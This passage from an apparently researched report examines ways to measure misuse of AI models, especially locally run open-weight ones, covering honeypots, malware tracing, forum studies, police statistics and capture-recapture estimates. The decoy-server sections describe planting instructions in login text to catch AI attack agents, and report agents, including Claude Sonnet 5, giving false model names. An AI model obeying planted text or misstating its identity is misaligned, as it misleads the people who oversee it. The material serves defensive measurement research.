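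In principle, a cloud company that rents out processors could use this method to count harmful requests to models that its customers run themselves. At present, only the customers can log these requests. But the score is too low for a raw count. A detector of this quality might catch 80 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless ones. If 200 in every million requests are harmful, it would flag 160 harmful requests and almost 100,000 harmless ones. Subtracting the expected false alarms would not help much, because an error of one percentage point in the estimated false alarm rate would change the result by about 10,000.

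### What is in use, and what the operator has to do

Most of these methods already work at scale for other kinds of data. Their use on AI safeguards is much less advanced.

| Method | Established use | Use on AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals | Ordinary software monitoring | Crisis referrals by chatbots, under three US states' laws |
| Clio | Research on how people use Claude | Anthropic looks for misuse and checks classifiers, with links to accounts |
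| Secure aggregation | Health and device statistics | No known use |
| Differential privacy | Google's usage statistics | No known use for demand counts |
| Attested hardware | Google's usage statistics, private AI services | Prototype that proves a safeguard ran |
| Noisy fingerprints | None known | Tests on datasets |
| Processor activity | None known | Tests on open-weight models |

Some of these methods could use the signals from OpenAI's customer-held monitoring, but Tetali describes the wider effort to combine safeguards with privacy technology as an open area. A provider could start with the methods in the first four rows without waiting for new research. It could keep running totals by category, add noise where the numbers are small, and use secure aggregation to combine its figures with its competitors'.

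All of these methods depend on the operator to install the counter, send all the traffic through it and enter the true number. Cryptography can show that a figure is in range and that nobody read the individual reports, and attested hardware can show which program produced the total, but neither can force a company to take part. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which recommends privacy technologies for monitoring how security professionals use AI, notes that developers have a commercial reason to compete by monitoring less, because users may prefer it. A method that reveals only totals weakens that incentive because customers give up less privacy, but a service with no counting at all is still simpler to offer.

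A law could require hosted services to count safeguard activations. But when a model runs on a private computer, the operator may be the person who wants ransomware, and that person can remove a counter as easily as the model's refusals.

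## Estimating misuse of local models from outside

When someone runs a model on a private computer, investigators can study only what leaves that computer, such as malware on a victim's network, a boast on a forum or a victim's report of fraud. These traces can show that somebody attempted harm, that the harm happened, or only that the tools were available. Investigators cannot use them to produce a demand count, because a refusal on a private computer leaves no trace outside it. The EU's Code of Practice suggests several ways for developers to study such traces, and researchers have tried some of them on a large scale.

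### Tracing malware to a model

Some malware asks a language model to write code while it runs, so the program has to contain its prompts and, if it uses a hosted model, an API key that gives it access to the provider's service. In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe a year-long search for such keys on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. They found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. Most were leaks with no malicious purpose, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. They also searched for prompts inside programs and used a language model to judge whether they looked malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware of this kind.

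Searching VirusTotal for malware that contains keys or prompts shows which programs exist, but not whether they infected anyone. The keys are for hosted services, whose providers can log the requests themselves. Malware that calls a model on the attacker's own hardware needs no provider's key, so only the search for prompts could find it. If a local model wrote the ransomware in advance, both searches will probably fail, because the finished code needs neither a prompt nor a key.

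Investigators usually need the attacker to make a mistake to detect misuse of a local model. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes one case as unusual because the attackers left their development framework on a device that Sophos could examine. Sophos writes that AI assistance is invisible in the data defenders collect in many incidents, and that the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can prove.

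### Decoy servers

Defenders can also set up a honeypot, a decoy server with no real users, and record who attacks it. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, looked for AI agents that break into computers on their own this way. They put decoys at ten internet addresses and hid instructions in the login message and other text. An ordinary attack program ignores such instructions, but an AI agent may follow them. To rule out people, they also measured response times, since their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

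The decoys in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* project recorded 8,130,731 attempts in about three months, of which eight may have come from AI agents. One of the eight often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, so it was more likely a person. By December 2025 the project's dashboard showed 16.6 million interactions and 14 possible agents, three of which had also responded quickly enough to pass the timing test.

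These counts of attempts leave out anyone who asks a model for an attack script and then runs it by hand. The test has also become less reliable because developers train newer models to ignore planted instructions. A low count in 2026 could mean that few agents attack servers or that most of those that do now ignore the planted instructions.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, use decoys that offer the attacker something valuable, such as a set of passwords, rather than planted instructions. To reach it, the agent has to name its model to open a connection and then write short work records, such as a log entry for planned maintenance. Agents often give a false name. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models before its own. The researchers therefore ignore placeholders and commonly borrowed names and accept the first plausible name that remains,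 which was correct in 89 percent of runs. If no name is usable, their software compares short letter sequences in the agent's writing with samples from known models.

Together, the two methods identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 percent of test runs on two of the decoys. When six models were told to give a false name, the names became much less useful, but the models' writing still helped identify them. Comparing writing always picks the closest known model, so a privately retrained model could be counted under another model's name. Even a correct name does not show where the attacker ran the model.

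A decoy can also pose as an AI server instead of a target for AI. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) used four servers that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, and appeared to have been left open to the internet. Over 84 days from late June 2026, the servers logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Almost four fifths of these were only requests for information about the server or its models. About 56,000 requests were attempts to use a model, often with a test question such as 7 times 8. Visitors also tried 501 times to download versions of models with the refusals removed, but only 19 prompts were requests for something plainly harmful, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

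That is about one harmful prompt in 3,000, but this rate is not a reliable estimate for local models in general. The decoys had no model behind them and gave simple prepared answers, so a visitor with a serious request may have left after the first test. More importantly, the visitors were looking for somebody else's computer to use, which a criminal with a good graphics processor has no reason to do.

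### Criminal forums and model repositories

Forums show what criminals tell each other about AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025, grouped them by topic with software, and analysed 3,203 of them closely. They found that criminals used AI mainly for spam, social media bots and some romance scams. Skilled members used it for routine programming, while ready-made attack scripts were mostly more useful to beginners than AI was. They also saw encouraging signs that mainstream models' safeguards were limiting misuse.

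The study measures interest and reported use, and Hughes and colleagues say they were not trying to establish whether anyone had committed a crime with AI. Counting threads by topic is also unreliable. On a set of boards devoted to AI, where the correct topic was obvious, the software assigned no topic to 43.7 percent of threads. A language model the researchers used to find threads about programming with AI was wrong about roughly two in ten of the threads it selected.

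*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, divides fraud into six stages. The stages in which criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money contained only eight mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events. Most of the AI discussion was about the tools and skills that fraudsters acquire beforehand. AI may matter less once a fraud is under way, but people also have good reason not to describe a crime while committing it.

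Repositories of models and code, such as Hugging Face with its thousands of altered models, measure only availability.

### Reports from victims and police

Police figures come closer to measuring completed harm. In 2025 the FBI gave complaints that mentioned AI their own category for the first time. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. A complaint is counted there only if somebody recognises that AI was involved. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion that year, and the FBI could confirm AI's involvement in $632 million of it, or about 7 percent. The FBI said the AI figures could be too low.

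A victim who receives a fake voice message cannot tell which model made it or whether that model ran on the fraudster's laptop. The FBI's total therefore combines misuse of local and hosted models. It could also rise in 2026 only because more victims learn to mention AI when they complain.

Labels on reports of child sexual abuse material can mislead. NCMEC, the US center that receives these reports, has a "Generative AI" box on its reporting form, but Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies mean different things when they tick it. Most of the AI-related reports for 2025 came from Amazon's scans of training data. Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 items it had detected. They confirmed only 4,376 as abuse material and found that the other 99.6 percent were false alarms.

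For the same year, NCMEC lists more than 7,000 reports of users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. This count comes closer to measuring the harm, but the reports come mostly from companies that scan their own services. An offender who makes such images on a private computer is counted only after sharing or uploading them on a service that a company scans.

### Chats that volunteers share

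Researchers could also ask people for their conversations. For WildChat, a dataset published in 2024, researchers collected a million conversations by giving people free access to ChatGPT, a hosted model, through their website in exchange for permission to collect the chats. To study local models this way, researchers would need volunteers to install software that uploads their chats, or to export the chats manually.

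Donated chats would record attempts at misuse and, unlike the other evidence, refusals. But they could not be used to estimate how often all users attempt misuse, because a person who wants ransomware is unlikely to volunteer, and others may delete embarrassing chats before sharing the rest. The method would work better for measuring false alarms. If local models often refuse to help nurses with questions about overdoses, chats from a few hundred nurses could show it, and the nurses would have little reason to hide them.

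### Estimating cases that are on no list

Each of these sources misses cases. If two of them cover the same kind of case, an analyst can use their overlap to estimate how many both have missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied it to online crime, using two major lists of phishing websites to estimate how many existed.

Suppose the police know of 120 frauds committed with local models in a year, and a database built from news reports has 80. Sixteen cases appear on both lists. The police therefore know of 16 of the database's 80 cases, or 20 percent. If they also know of 20 percent of all cases, the total is 120 divided by 0.2, or 600. In general,

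estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists

and here 120 × 80 / 16 = 600. The two lists together contain 184 different cases, so the estimate implies that 416 are on neither.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies these methods to deaths in Gaza, sets out the assumptions behind the simplest version. The population must not change between the two lists. Every case must have the same nonzero chance of appearing on a given list. Appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other, and cases must be matched without error.

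The lists are probably not independent. Journalists often learn of a fraud from the police, and large frauds attract the attention of both. This makes the overlap larger than chance would produce, and the estimate too low. If the lists cover different regions or kinds of crime, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, replace the assumption of independence with a plausible range for the dependence, which they used to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. They measure dependence with an odds ratio. In the fraud example, this is the odds that the police know of a case in the news database, divided by the odds that they know of a case outside it. A value of 1 means that the lists are independent. With 104 cases known only to the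 police and 64 only in the database,

cases on neither list = odds ratio × (104 × 64) / 16 = odds ratio × 416.

| Odds ratio | Cases on neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 208 | 392 |
| 1 | 416 | 600 |
| 2 | 832 | 1,016 |
| 4 | 1,664 | 1,848 |

An analyst cannot tell from the two lists which row is correct, and has to judge that from knowledge of how the police and journalists find their cases. If the odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4, the estimate ranges from about 390 to 1,850, before allowing for chance.

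Matching errors can distort the estimate similarly. If the analyst overlooks four of the 16 matches because the police and a newspaper describe the same fraud differently, the estimate rises to 800. Four false matches would lower it to 480. Frauds committed with AI are harder to match than phishing websites because they have no identifier, like a web address, that can appear on both lists.

The main public databases of AI incidents would be hard to match with each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, while the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The two databases define an incident slightly differently. The OECD's monitor sometimes records a news story that combines several events, and the AI Incident Database sometimes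 groups closely related events under one title.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases also rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking AI companies. Two databases that share this bias will overlap more than independent ones would, so an estimate of the total number of incidents based on that overlap will be too low.

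The estimate is also unreliable when the lists barely overlap. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) deals with modern slavery, where each list usually contains only a small share of the victims and some pairs of lists have no one in common. With no overlap, the simple formula divides by zero. With two matches, the fraud estimate would be 4,800, and a third match would cut it to 3,200.

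At best, capture-recapture estimates how many cases the police or the press could have found, so it leaves out cases that had no chance of reaching either list. If there were 5,000 more frauds whose victims never noticed that AI was involved, the police and the news database would still have 120 and 80 AI cases, and the estimate would still be 600. Assuming an odds ratio of about 13 would produce the right total, but nobody could work out that value from the lists. Refusals on private computers and failed attempts that nobody else sees are missing for the same reason.

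### A panel of companies that host open models

Disease surveillance can track a trend without finding every case. In the United States, clinics in a network called ILINet report each week how many patients they saw and how many of those had a flu-like illness. Many people with flu never visit a doctor, but if the same clinics report in the same way every week, a rise in the percentage of patients with flu-like illness is a useful warning.

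Companies that host open-weight models could form a similar panel. Each member would run the same classifier and report the number of harmful and total requests for each model. Suppose the panel finds 10 harmful cyber requests per million in May and 15 per million in July, after a stronger open model appears. If membership, customers and the classifier have stayed the same, harmful use has probably grown on those services. The figures by model would show whether the new model accounts for the increase.

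The panel could also help show whether users move to hosted open models when closed providers tighten their safeguards. If a closed provider's count falls just as the panel's rate rises, some users may have switched. To test this, an analyst would need to compare several cases of tightened safeguards, since a new open model released in the same week could produce the same pattern.

The panel would be a poor guide to misuse on private computers. Clinics miss people who stay at home with flu, but those people are not usually trying to avoid being counted. Someone who runs ransomware prompts on a laptop may have chosen it to avoid being counted. Hosts that advertise complete privacy would probably refuse to join. Publishing the members' names would help criminals avoid those services, but keeping the names secret would make the figures harder for outsiders to check.

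A panel could measure how many harmful requests its members' services receive if the members counted those requests separately from refusals and blocks. The figures would still exclude models that people run on their own hardware. Scaling them up to all open-weight use would require knowing how much local use there is, which download counts, router traffic and scans of exposed servers do not show.

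### Tracking a model after its release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews three proposed ways to identify open-weight models after people copy and alter them. A developer can put a watermark into the model's parameters, either as a pattern in the numbers or as an unusual behaviour that a tester can trigger. Researchers can compare the parameters of two models to find out whether one descends from the other. Developers can also use cryptography to prove how they trained a model, for example that they left out a certain kind of harmful data.

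Watermarks and comparisons could help an investigator identify an altered model on a criminal's seized computer. They could also show which models people most often strip of their refusals and republish. This would improve the figures on availability, but it would not show how many prompts people typed. Proof of training concerns what happened before release, so it does not measure misuse.

Watermarks, model family trees and proof of training are not ready for routine use across the whole market. Casper and colleagues report that common changes, such as storing a model's parameters less precisely or training it further, can make current watermarks for its output undetectable. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from their parameters alone, but covering a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the methods do not yet handle models made by merging several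 parents. Proof of training is still far too expensive for large models.

Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models and several image and video generators, though they caution that a developer may use a method without reporting it. AISI thinks these methods could be useful even though people can get around them with some effort, much as fingerprints are useful to the police. It sees getting the sites that distribute models to adopt them as the main obstacle.

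How much a method intrudes on privacy depends on what it identifies. Comparing published parameters reveals nothing about the people who use a model. A watermark shared by every copy identifies only the model, but one unique to each copy could identify the person who downloaded it, if the website kept a record. AISI's list of possible measures also includes "know your customer" checks, in which developers gather information about users and decide who gets access. For a model with public parameters, such checks would end anonymous downloads for students and small laboratories, while a criminal could still get a copy from someone who had passed the checks.

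Decoys affect ordinary users less, because those users have little reason to connect to them, but some decoys do much more than record an attack. Pasquini and colleagues mention systems that plant files to run code on the attacker's computer, which they regard as a form of hacking back and therefore not generally usable. Forum research involves people who never agreed to take part. Hughes and colleagues obtained ethics committee approval, did not name the forums and altered every quotation.

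Software that reported harmful prompts directly from private computers would provide much better data if users could not remove it. It would also report a great deal of legitimate work. For example, Hughes and colleagues ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b locally to sort their criminal forum threads, so that the data stayed under their control.
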